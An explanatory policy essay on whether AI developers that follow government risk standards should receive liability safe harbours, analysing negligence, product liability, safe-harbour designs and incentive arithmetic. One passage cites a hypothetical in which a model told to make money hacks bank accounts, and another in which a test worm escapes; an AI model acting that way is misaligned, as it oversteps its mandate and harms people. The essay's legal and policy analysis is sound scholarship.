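# Liability safe harbours for AI developers who adopt government risk management standards

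## How AI developers can be liable, and what a safe harbour changes

A liability safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes a party's liability once that party has met stated conditions. In the version that legislators and scholars have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI), the government writes or formally adopts a risk management standard, and a developer (a company that trains AI models) that follows it faces less liability if its model later contributes to harm. A developer can choose not to follow the standard and keep its ordinary exposure to lawsuits, so the value of the safe harbour to a developer depends on how large that exposure is and how much of it the safe harbour removes.

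In the United States, the standards would most likely come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator and cannot punish companies for ignoring its advice on AI. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops guidelines and tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Some state legislatures already point companies to NIST's framework or to ISO 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which is not a government body. Fryc found in *Incentives or Obligations?* that following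 the same framework earns a company different legal protection in different states.

### Tort law and negligence

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim money in a civil court. American tort law is mostly state law. Judges made most of it case by case, and legislatures can override them. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the purposes of tort law as compensation, deterrence and punishment. Arguments about AI safety rely mostly on deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

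Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff has to show that each of four things is more likely than not to be true.

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract, so a developer can owe a duty to someone who has never used its model. This duty is broad for physical injury and property damage but narrow for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, and concludes that nobody would be liable in negligence under current doctrine.

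The next element is breach, which means the defendant did not meet the standard of care, the level of precaution a reasonable developer would have taken. A jury normally decides whether the defendant met that standard, after hearing from experts and learning what other companies in the field do.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the breach was a "proximate" cause, meaning one connected to the injury directly enough that courts think it right to make the defendant pay. Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise, such as death, illness or wrecked property.

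Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) used three invented cases in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* to illustrate how liability might work for the most capable models. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable in all three cases, but warned that there was almost no case law on general-purpose models to confirm this.

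### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. One branch covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought developing frontier AI could conceivably count as one, but Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to expect courts to refuse. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. They are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and dangerous AI capabilities are likely to spread. A legislature could still impose strict liability by statute. Ramakrishnan gives the design of new pathogens as an example of a capability that might plausibly qualify.

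The other branch is product liability, which lets someone injured by a defective product recover from the seller without proving carelessness. Under the classic formula, quoted by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, the seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". The rule is often less harsh than this wording suggests. A claim that a chatbot's safeguards were too weak is a claim about design, and courts use two main tests for design defects. One is based on what consumers expect of the product. The other weighs the design's risks against its usefulness, and Clune (2024) observes that this test closely mirrors negligence.

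It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case leaves no appeal ruling on the question. Even if courts held that AI models are products, product liability would apply only to those sold or distributed commercially. That would exclude models that developers use only in-house, stolen models, and many of those that developers give away.

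### When a criminal stands between developer and victim

A plaintiff's case is hardest when a user sets out to do harm. Lawyers call the user's crime an intervening cause, because it comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. Courts were once more willing to find that such a crime ended the defendant's responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which misuse by someone else defeats the claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

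AI companies have publicly warned of serious misuse and promised to guard against it, which makes it easier to prove that a harm was foreseeable. But foreseeability also depends on how specifically the event is described. Abungu (2026), writing about AI agents, expects plaintiffs to frame the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular failure. For example, a developer could plainly foresee that somebody would eventually ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, but perhaps not that a particular user would get that help with a particular trick on a particular date. Courts have no formula for choosing between the two descriptions.

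Judges can also stop a case earlier by ruling that the defendant owed no duty, partly on public policy grounds, to protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan points out that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence, though some unlicensed buyers will certainly crash. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse and others have not, and AI developers may well face similarly inconsistent rulings. Ramakrishnan finds the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible. But he also thinks virtually no court would hold a developer liable just because a model that teaches programming very well eventually taught a thief.

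A Florida lawsuit is now testing these doctrines. Survivors and families of those killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, the suspect allegedly used beforehand. OpenAI's defence has touched on nearly every doctrine above. The company argued in a motion that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

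A man killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate has sued OpenAI in California state court, and his estate has sued in federal court there. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed both suits to continue, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged the user to harm himself. He did not decide whether OpenAI is liable for either.

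### What compliance is worth without a statute

If a developer has followed NIST's framework and no legislature has said what legal benefit that brings, the default rule applies. Compliance with a safety rule is evidence that the defendant took reasonable care, but the jury may still find negligence. This rule goes back at least to a railway case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1892. Yoka (2025) quotes a California court as saying that compliance with regulations or trade custom "does not necessarily eliminate negligence". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, gives the same rule for the United States as a whole.

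Breaking a safety rule hurts a defendant's case more than complying with one helps it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, treats someone who breaks a safety statute without excuse as negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to. The usual reason for giving compliance less weight is that safety rules set only a minimum. Federal law, for instance, defines a vehicle safety standard as a minimum and states that a carmaker which meets it can still be liable at common law. Voluntary guidance carries less weight than a statute, whether a developer follows it or not. A developer that departs from NIST's framework has broken no statute, so the plaintiff can use the departure only as evidence.

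Fryc goes further and argues that following NIST or ISO standards can be decisive in most strict liability cases, but the precedents do not support this. Those on reasonable care, which involve a school district and a cruise line, establish only that a jury may hear about such standards. Some courts exclude that evidence in product cases, as Pennsylvania did in late 2023. In *Evidence of Compliance*, Wittlin calls this a minority position. Fryc's argument is stronger for punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish. Following industry standards has often helped companies avoid them, though not companies that knew of a remaining danger and did nothing about it.

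### One lawsuit under five rules

A safe harbour replaces this default with a rule more favourable to the developer. Such rules vary widely in strength, as a hypothetical case can show.

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model through a chat service. It has followed a government standard that calls for testing whether the model can help with biological weapons and for safeguards to block such help. A user with some laboratory training evades the safeguards by disguising the purpose of his questions, gets help with a pathogen and releases it in a railway station. Forty people die and 300 fall ill. The user is in prison and has no money, so the victims and their families sue the developer. The developer's files contain a memo from an engineer who noticed the same method of evasion three months before the attack and proposed a cheap fix. Managers postponed the fix, which the standard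 did not specifically require.

If the court finds that the developer owed a duty, that the attack was foreseeable, and that the fix would have prevented it, the families must still prove breach. These are generous assumptions, and if the families failed on any of them, the developer would win without a safe harbour. A safe harbour can change the verdict here only because the developer complied with the standard but was arguably still careless. It would not protect a developer that had ignored the standard, and a developer that had been careful in every respect should win without it, though it would still have legal costs.

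The weakest protection is a statute that makes compliance *evidence of care*, which mostly codifies the default rule. Arkansas has such a statute for products, and Mitchell Williams' *Is the Violation of a Statute Negligence Per Se* notes that the defendant must prove it complied. In the pathogen case, the developer shows the jury its test records, and the families produce the memo. The families still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have made the fix. They probably succeed, because failing to take a cheap precaution against a known route to mass death makes a strong negligence case.

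A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that the court must accept until evidence overturns it. Here, the conclusion is that the developer took reasonable care. This adds fairly little in a negligence suit, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. If ordinary evidence of carelessness can rebut the presumption, the memo is enough to rebut it, and the families probably win again.

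The presumption becomes powerful when the legislature limits what can rebut it. Under a 2003 Texas statute, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if its design met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. To rebut the presumption, the plaintiff must prove either that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it. The Supreme Court of Texas applied the statute in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, a case brought by a passenger left quadriplegic by a crash. She had fastened a detachable seat belt across her shoulder but not her lap. Her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten the same belt in its detached state, and 50 did it wrong. A jury found the federal standards inadequate, and the trial court awarded her just under $26 million.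 The Supreme Court reversed, holding as a matter of law that she had not rebutted the presumption, and she recovered nothing from Honda.

Under a rule like that one, the families need to prove that the standard was inadequate, but the memo proves only that the developer was careless. They could argue that any standard that overlooked so simple a disguise was inadequate, but Milburn's defeat suggests that this argument is hard to win. The developer probably wins, unless it also kept the problem from the agency responsible for the standard.

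Under a *cap on damages*, the families must prove everything they would have to prove without a safe harbour, and on these facts they probably succeed. If the jury puts their losses at $600 million and the cap is $150 million, they collect a quarter of that, or about $440,000 for each person killed or infected. A cap is not always worth more to a developer than a strong presumption, because a cap higher than the value of everything the company owns does not reduce what it could actually pay.

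With an *affirmative defence*, the defendant defeats the claim by proving a particular fact, even if the rest of the claim is true. Here the developer has to prove that it complied with the standard by running the tests and installing the safeguards it prescribes. If it can, the families lose despite the memo. If its records are missing or its tests fell short, it loses only the defence, and the families still have to prove negligence.

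The wording of the standard matters a great deal here. A court can check compliance with a list of specific tests. But if the standard requires developers to deal appropriately with the risks they find, the memo becomes evidence of non-compliance, and the jury decides a question very close to ordinary negligence.

*Full immunity* means that victims have no claim to bring. The result can be the same as with a successful affirmative defence, but it comes sooner. The developer files proof of compliance, perhaps an official certificate, and asks the judge to dismiss the suit before either side has to hand over documents, so the families lose without learning that the memo exists. Immunity can also be unconditional. The familiar model is Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal statute under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Van der Merwe and his co-authors judged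 such broad immunity unwise for frontier AI and left open whether conditional immunity would be wise.

### The other terms of the trade

Two safe harbours of the same form can give very different protection, depending largely on which claims they cover. If the statute bars negligence claims but not product liability claims, the families in the pathogen case can still sue over a defective design. Colorado's original AI statute offered a defence against actions by the state attorney general, which would not have stopped a private suit like theirs.

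It also matters which defendants the statute protects. If the user had reached the model through another company's laboratory-assistant app, that company would be a deployer, a business that puts someone else's model to use, and the families could seek compensation from it if the statute protected only developers. Several state bills that Fryc describes would protect both, on different terms. Developers would have to test and audit their systems and file a data sheet with the attorney general covering training data, foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. A safe harbour could also cover researchers. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that when a federal agency collected public comments on AI accountability, some commenters doubted that companies should have a safe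 harbour for harm from their systems, while a number wanted one for people who test those systems in good faith.

A legislature can also limit a safe harbour by size of harm, either withdrawing protection above some threshold of deaths or dollars, or offering protection only above it. Forty deaths might fall above or below that threshold. The legislature can also exclude recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The managers who read the memo and postponed the fix may have been reckless. But the exclusion helps the families only if they can learn enough to allege recklessness, and under full immunity the developer may not have to disclose the memo.

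Finally, someone has to decide whether the developer complied. If developers certify themselves, a jury may have to decide years later, after hearing experts on both sides. Alternatively, an agency or an independent verification organisation (a private body that government licenses or designates to check developers against standards) could decide in advance. The U.S. Code (2023) already does something similar for sellers of anti-terrorism technology. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security has approved a product, a seller sued after an attack is presumed to have a complete defence, and only evidence of fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application can overcome that presumption. Under a rule like that, the trial in the pathogen case would focus on what the developer had told its examiner rather than on the memo.

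## The case for reducing liability in return for adopting a government standard

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which rules, or gaps in the rules, were holding AI back. A month later the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre that works on epidemics and biological weapons, asked in its response for an accreditation and certification programme at NIST that would clarify who is liable when AI contributes to biological harm (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025, *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*).

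Hopkins and her co-authors argue that Section 230 probably won't protect AI developers, which would leave developers open to negligence, product liability and public nuisance claims. They cite Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI now writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking and choosing among other people's content. Gorsuch was setting out a position for the sake of argument, and the Court never ruled on it. Hopkins and her co-authors want a "safe harbor for actions taken to mitigate potential high-consequence biological harms", so that companies can release useful biological tools without risking the whole business on each one.

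Under the scheme, the administration would direct CAISI to write biosecurity standards after taking public comment. The standards would cover capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help someone do dangerous biology, and mitigations, the steps a developer takes if the model can. An existing NIST programme that accredits laboratories would then accredit private examiners. A developer that wanted protection would show an examiner that it complied with CAISI's standards and receive a certificate. Congress would also override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters such as biosecurity.

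The protection is modest, since Hopkins and colleagues don't ask for a statute that bars claims. They expect that under existing common law a certificate would be "strong evidence" that a company had followed best practice, and that this would "effectively shield" it from lawsuits. But strong evidence would not necessarily shield the company, since a jury could still find the engineer's memo in the pathogen case more persuasive. The certificate would help the developer much more in a case with no memo, where the two sides disagreed about whether it had run the right tests.

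Hopkins and her co-authors propose private examiners because they think CAISI, which does its own testing in-house, could never keep up with a large number of models. A company waiting to be tested would have to delay its launch or go ahead without the legal protection. Hopkins and her co-authors dislike a California bill, SB 813, because it would have let developers shop around for the most lenient certifier. In their scheme, every examiner would apply the standards that CAISI wrote.

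### A target known in advance

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer finds out what reasonable care required when a jury decides, after somebody has been hurt. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wants government to license private bodies to certify developers, warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the first real AI standards will otherwise come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic". What those standards cover will also depend on which accident reaches court first. Most tort suits end in settlement or dismissal, so other companies learn little from them, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries.

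Ball also points out that legal uncertainty in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine and aeroplane makers, day-care providers and even town governments. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal programme that pays for vaccine injuries.

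Senator Cynthia Lummis made the same case for her federal bill, which would offer AI developers a safe harbour in exchange for disclosure. She described it as "predictable standards that encourage safer AI development", according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

Small developers have a particular reason to want a written standard. Juries judge care partly by what other companies do, and the largest AI companies now run a common set of expensive biological tests. Hopkins and colleagues worry that a start-up or university group that can't afford these tests will look careless by comparison. It is unclear whether a court would hold a university to the practices of a company like OpenAI. A government standard could resolve this uncertainty by requiring less of developers whose models pose less risk, though the Johns Hopkins proposal doesn't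 guarantee that, and certification also costs money.

AI developers seem to want government guidance, at least on biological risks. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, reported that AI companies consistently told them it would be useful for government to signal which biological risks to test for. As of March 2025, the government had given no clear signal. They compare the AI companies' situation with that of companies that make DNA to order. In 2006 a journalist bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. Federal guidance later specified which customers and orders suppliers should screen, which narrowed the task enough for companies to manage. Hopkins and colleagues add that following the guidance helps reduce a supplier's potential liability, but they cite no lawsuit in which it did.

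A federal standard gives developers certainty only as long as officials keep it up to date, as the later history of DNA screening shows. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal screening framework within 90 days. By late October no new version had appeared, and suppliers could only assume that guidance from 2023 still applied. Johns Hopkins complained about this in its October submission. An AI developer that had built its legal defence on a federal standard could find itself in the same position.

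Vague wording would also undermine a safe harbour. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law never defines "severe risk", the term on which its liability provision depends. Khan cites the precedent of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

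The certainty argument holds for standards that list particular tests, but it is much weaker for those that only require developers to manage risk well. It is also partly an argument for publishing standards rather than for cutting liability. Even under the default rule, a good federal standard would give juries a better basis for their decisions than conflicting expert testimony. The safe harbour adds a promise that juries won't require more than the standard does, and developers would adopt the standard in return for that promise.

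### What government knows and developers don't

A developer knows its own model better than any official does, but it may not know which pathogen a terrorist group has been trying to make, or which step in the process keeps defeating the group. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence among federal capabilities "that no private company can replicate". A standard would let officials use what they know without revealing it. They could tell every developer to test whether its model helps with a certain laboratory technique, and not explain why they chose it.

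Khan accepts that these assets are real but doubts that government can use them yet. CAISI's staff would need security clearances, and other agencies would need a channel for passing classified material to an office in the Commerce Department. Those arrangements don't exist in usable form, and she thinks creating them may be much harder than gathering the intelligence.

Some of the useful knowledge isn't secret, however. In the summer of 2024 the Johns Hopkins centre brought together experts in biology, AI and national security, who identified seven capabilities of AI models that could contribute to the worst biological events. A small developer with no biologist on staff would gain a lot from such a list, whoever wrote it.

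Government could simply give its advice away, so the case for offering legal protection in return for adoption has to be that acting on the advice costs money, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who will never know that an attack failed. OpenAI's position on this question is unclear. It wrote in June 2026 that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", yet in April it had backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm on certain conditions, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if "blanket" means unconditional. Khan calls OpenAI's principle a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves open whether a company that complied would have a safe harbour or only some evidence of care.

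If part of a standard is classified, neither a jury nor the victims' lawyers can read it, and nobody can argue in open court about whether the developer met it. A safe harbour that relied on such a standard would therefore almost have to use an official certificate of compliance.

### Starting before Congress acts

Supporters also say that a voluntary scheme can begin sooner than a mandatory one, and the events of 2026 give them some support. By August three states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, but Congress was still considering several bills, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The White House had already acted. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities,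 as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The order also told them to design a voluntary framework for developers. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, The Next Web reports. The signed version asks companies to submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release.

ARI also wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials willing to block releases don't need to wait for Congress to act or for developers to volunteer, so this point should not be overstated.

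Voluntary standards are easier to revise, too. Before an agency changes a binding rule, federal law generally requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and give its reasons. This can take far longer than hackers need to find a new way around a model's safeguards. Khan points out that the same procedure helps stop companies from quietly shaping the rules that bind them, so a standard that officials can revise quickly is also easier for the industry to influence. Hopkins and her co-authors want public comment on their standard even though it would be voluntary.

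The larger problem is that the speed argument applies to the standard but not to the liability protection. NIST can publish a standard whenever it likes, but to change tort law, supporters need Congress or one state legislature after another, which is the same slow process that holds up a mandate. The Johns Hopkins scheme mostly avoids this problem by relying on existing common law, but as a result it offers only the weak protection described above.

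However long a voluntary scheme takes to pass, it keeps the advantage of letting developers use other methods. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an earlier essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a start-up that has found its own way of preventing most harm. It could ignore the official practices, sell its product and leave the remaining risk to its insurer. Under a mandate, it would have to follow the rule even if its own method were better.

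### Freedom to look for problems

In the pathogen case, the engineer's memo was the developer's most useful safety document, but also its most legally damaging one, because it showed that the company knew about the weakness. A company worried about lawsuits might respond by fixing such problems faster. It might also respond by discussing them by telephone instead of in writing, and by avoiding tests whose results could be used against it.

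Ramakrishnan takes the second possibility seriously. He calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, because society relies so heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. Supporters of a safe harbour can cite this criticism, but he proposes a different remedy. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers and reduce the risks they find, and he considers this urgent.

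It is hard to find out how often fear of a lawsuit has stopped an AI company from running a test, since a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Even if this happens often, only some safe harbours would help. If ordinary evidence of carelessness can overturn the protection, an engineer's memo about a safety problem could still be used against the company, so she has the same reason as before not to write it. If the protection depends only on a checklist, she can write freely, but her managers can also ignore the memo without legal consequences.

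A better design would reward the company for acting on what it finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes protections, modelled on existing regimes, under which an organisation can receive a lower penalty or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases don't qualify. In the pathogen case, this rule would protect a developer that reported and fixed the weakness, but not one that postponed the fix for three months. The public would also give up less, because the rule would reduce liability only for violations the company discloses.

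Offering developers some protection from liability has official precedent. NTIA notes that the federal National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended safe harbours, but in connection with new liability rules, so that proposal differs from one that only reduces liability.

### Telephones, electricity and intelligence

The arguments so far treat lower liability as something developers receive in exchange for better safety practices. Ball argues that developers shouldn't be liable for their users' crimes in the first place. He writes that if somebody uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball regards AI as the same kind of technology, one that nearly all other activity will come to depend on. In Hyperdimensional's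 *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he adds railways and the internet as examples and observes that the United States severely limited or abolished this sort of liability for all four.

Ball thinks the problem is worse for AI because negligence law limits developers' liability to harm they could have foreseen. People use intelligence for everything they do, so almost any harm is foreseeable. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody discovers a spring whose water gives full human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with their intelligence. He also expects lawyers to go after whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and it hurt somebody, Anthropic would be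 the easiest company to sue, however little it had to do with the harm.

The White House has adopted Ball's conclusion, or something close to it. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird found the recommendation's intended scope unclear.

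The obvious reply is that an AI developer, unlike a power company, can do something about a user's crime. A power company supplies the same electricity to a hospital and a forger, and a phone company carries calls without knowing what they are for. But a chatbot has to process a request to answer it, and its developer can train it to refuse or can block the user. Ball's own paper supports this reply. He lists monitoring use for illicit requests and making models resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around safeguards) among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility.

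The comparison with electricity fits better when a developer releases a model's weights, the files that anyone can download and run, because the developer usually can't monitor how the model is used after that. But Ball acknowledges that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Deciding whether to release the weights is then the developer's last chance to take precautions, and it isn't obvious that the law should disregard that decision.

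The story about the spring also makes negligence law sound harsher than it is. Someone who sold water to a future thief would be liable only if the seller had also been careless. Ball's point about Manus is more convincing, since plaintiffs in American litigation often look for a rich defendant.

Ball's argument does not match his proposal. If developers are like phone companies, they should have immunity whether or not they adopt a standard, and Ball doesn't believe that. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day and says it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and the taxpayer. He thinks any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the costs they impose on others. He also notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their history is therefore better evidence for replacing lawsuits with regulation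 than for replacing them with a standard that companies can decline.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a more defensible connection between the protection and the standard. It argues that it would be "unconscionable" for a developer with weak safeguards to escape liability by blaming the user who got around them, and that only developers whose safeguards failed against a sophisticated attack should have that defence. A safe harbour could make this workable by letting developers use the defence only if they had met the standard.

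### What adoption is worth to a developer

The economic case for the trade can be written as a short formula. Let *p* be the annual chance that a developer's model contributes to a catastrophe if the developer ignores the standard, and *r* the lower chance if it adopts the standard. Let *L* be the damage from the catastrophe. The developer would pay only a share *q* of that damage, because some victims would lose their cases and others couldn't collect. Let *s* be the share of the developer's liability that the safe harbour removes.

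A developer that ignores the standard expects to pay *qLp* a year. If it adopts without any legal protection, it expects to pay *qLr*, so adoption saves it

*qL*(*p* − *r*).

With a safe harbour it pays only (1 − *s*) of what remains, so adoption saves it

*qL*(*p* − *r*) + *sqLr*.

The second term is the reward that the safe harbour adds.

Suppose the standard cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, and courts would make the developer pay 20% of it. Without protection, adoption saves the developer $8 million a year in expected liability. Full protection (*s* = 1) adds $12 million, for a total of $20 million. If following the standard costs $15 million a year, the developer adopts it only with the safe harbour.

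Society benefits if the developer adopts the standard, which prevents $40 million of expected damage a year at a cost of $15 million. Without protection, the developer ignores the standard because it bears only a fifth of the damage and would therefore save only $8 million a year by adopting it. Victims as a group also benefit from the safe harbour, even though they lose the right to sue. Without the standard, they expect $100 million of damage a year and $20 million of compensation, a net loss of $80 million. With the standard and the safe harbour, they get no compensation, but their expected damage falls to $60 million.

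Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in liability, and adopting the standard would reduce that to $12 million. If the standard cost $5 million a year, the developer would adopt it anyway to save $8 million, and the safe harbour would only deprive victims of $12 million a year in expected compensation. If the standard cost $25 million, the developer wouldn't adopt it even with full protection from liability. The safe harbour is useful only if the standard costs between $8 million and $20 million, and legislators won't know whether it does.

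They may not need to offer full protection, though. If adoption costs $15 million, removing about 58% of the liability is enough to make it worthwhile. If a Johns Hopkins certificate reduced a developer's expected payments by only a third, adoption would be worth $12 million, less than it costs, and the developer would still decline.

These sums assume that somebody in the company has estimated the risk and believes the estimate, which Ball doubts. He concedes in Hyperdimensional that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. If so, the safe harbour is a weak incentive too, since companies will spend little to avoid damages they don't expect to owe. With *q* at 2% instead of 20%, full protection brings the value of adoption to just $2 million. A legislature could make the offer more attractive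 by also covering everyday lawsuits, which managers do worry about, but it would then be giving up claims that may be unrelated to the risks in the standard.

The most troubling feature of the formula is the *r* in the second term, because the more risk a standard leaves, the more liability the safe harbour can remove and the larger the added reward. With the other numbers unchanged, full protection gives these results for a strict standard, the original one and a weak one.

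| Yearly risk under the standard | Saved through lower risk | Added by full protection | Total value of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $16 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 0.6% | $8 million | $12 million | $20 million |
| 0.9% | $2 million | $18 million | $20 million |

The total is the same in every row. A developer with full protection gains as much from the weak standard as from the strict one, so it will prefer whichever is cheaper, and the risk of lawsuits will give it no financial reason to do more than that standard requires. In this example, however, victims are better off with the trade than without the standard only if the standard brings the yearly risk below 0.8%, which the weak one doesn't do.

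Partial protection gives the developer some reason to prefer the strict standard. If the safe harbour removes 60% of its liability, adopting the strict standard is worth $18.4 million a year to the developer, and adopting the weak one is worth $12.8 million. The developer would still choose the weak standard if it cost over $5.6 million a year less than the strict one.

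## The case for keeping or raising liability

Even a strict standard covers only the precautions its drafters thought of. Opponents of a safe harbour believe that a company that profits from a dangerous product should pay for the harm the product causes, and that the company will look for better precautions only while it expects to pay. Some would leave tort law as it is, while others think developers pay too little under it.

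### Precautions that the standard leaves out

In the earlier example, adopting the standard cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe to 0.6%, which left a developer that pays 20% of the damage with $12 million a year of expected liability. If an engineer then found a further precaution, not mentioned in the standard, that halved the chance to 0.3%, it would prevent $30 million of expected damage a year and save a liable developer $6 million of that liability. An immune developer would save nothing on liability, though it might still take the precaution to protect its reputation or because its managers don't want to contribute to a catastrophe.

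A safe harbour that removes only part of a developer's liability keeps part of the incentive to go beyond the standard. If it removes a share *s*, the precaution is worth (1 − *s*) × $6 million to the developer. At 58%, the share that made a $15 million standard just worth adopting, that comes to $2.5 million. If the legislature raises *s* to encourage adoption, it also weakens the incentive to go further.

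A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care has a similar effect, because some victims who would otherwise have won will lose. If it lowered the developer's expected share of the damage from 20% to 12%, the precaution would be worth $3.6 million to the developer. But if ordinary evidence of carelessness can rebut the presumption, a developer that ignores a cheap and obvious fix, like the one in the engineer's memo, still expects to lose in court, so it keeps nearly all of its incentive to make the fix. It loses more of its incentive to take precautions that experts disagree about, because a presumption matters most in close cases.

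By contrast, only an inadequate standard or dishonesty towards the government can rebut the Texas presumption. Under a rule like that, making the fix would barely improve the developer's legal position, though it would still have a good reason to be honest with the agency.

The calculation in favour of the trade also assumed that a developer who declined the standard would do nothing else about the risk. If the developer would have taken some other precaution, a safe harbour can make the public less safe. The standard costs $15 million. Suppose the engineer's precaution costs $5.5 million a year and halves the risk whether or not the developer adopts the standard. The table gives the developer's total yearly cost (precautions plus expected liability) under three legal rules.

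| What the developer does | Yearly risk | Pays 20% of the damage | Pays 20%, or nothing if it adopts the standard | Pays all of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $20 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Engineer's precaution only | 0.5% | $15.5 million | $15.5 million | $55.5 million |
| Standard only | 0.6% | $27 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| Both | 0.3% | $26.5 million | $20.5 million | $50.5 million |

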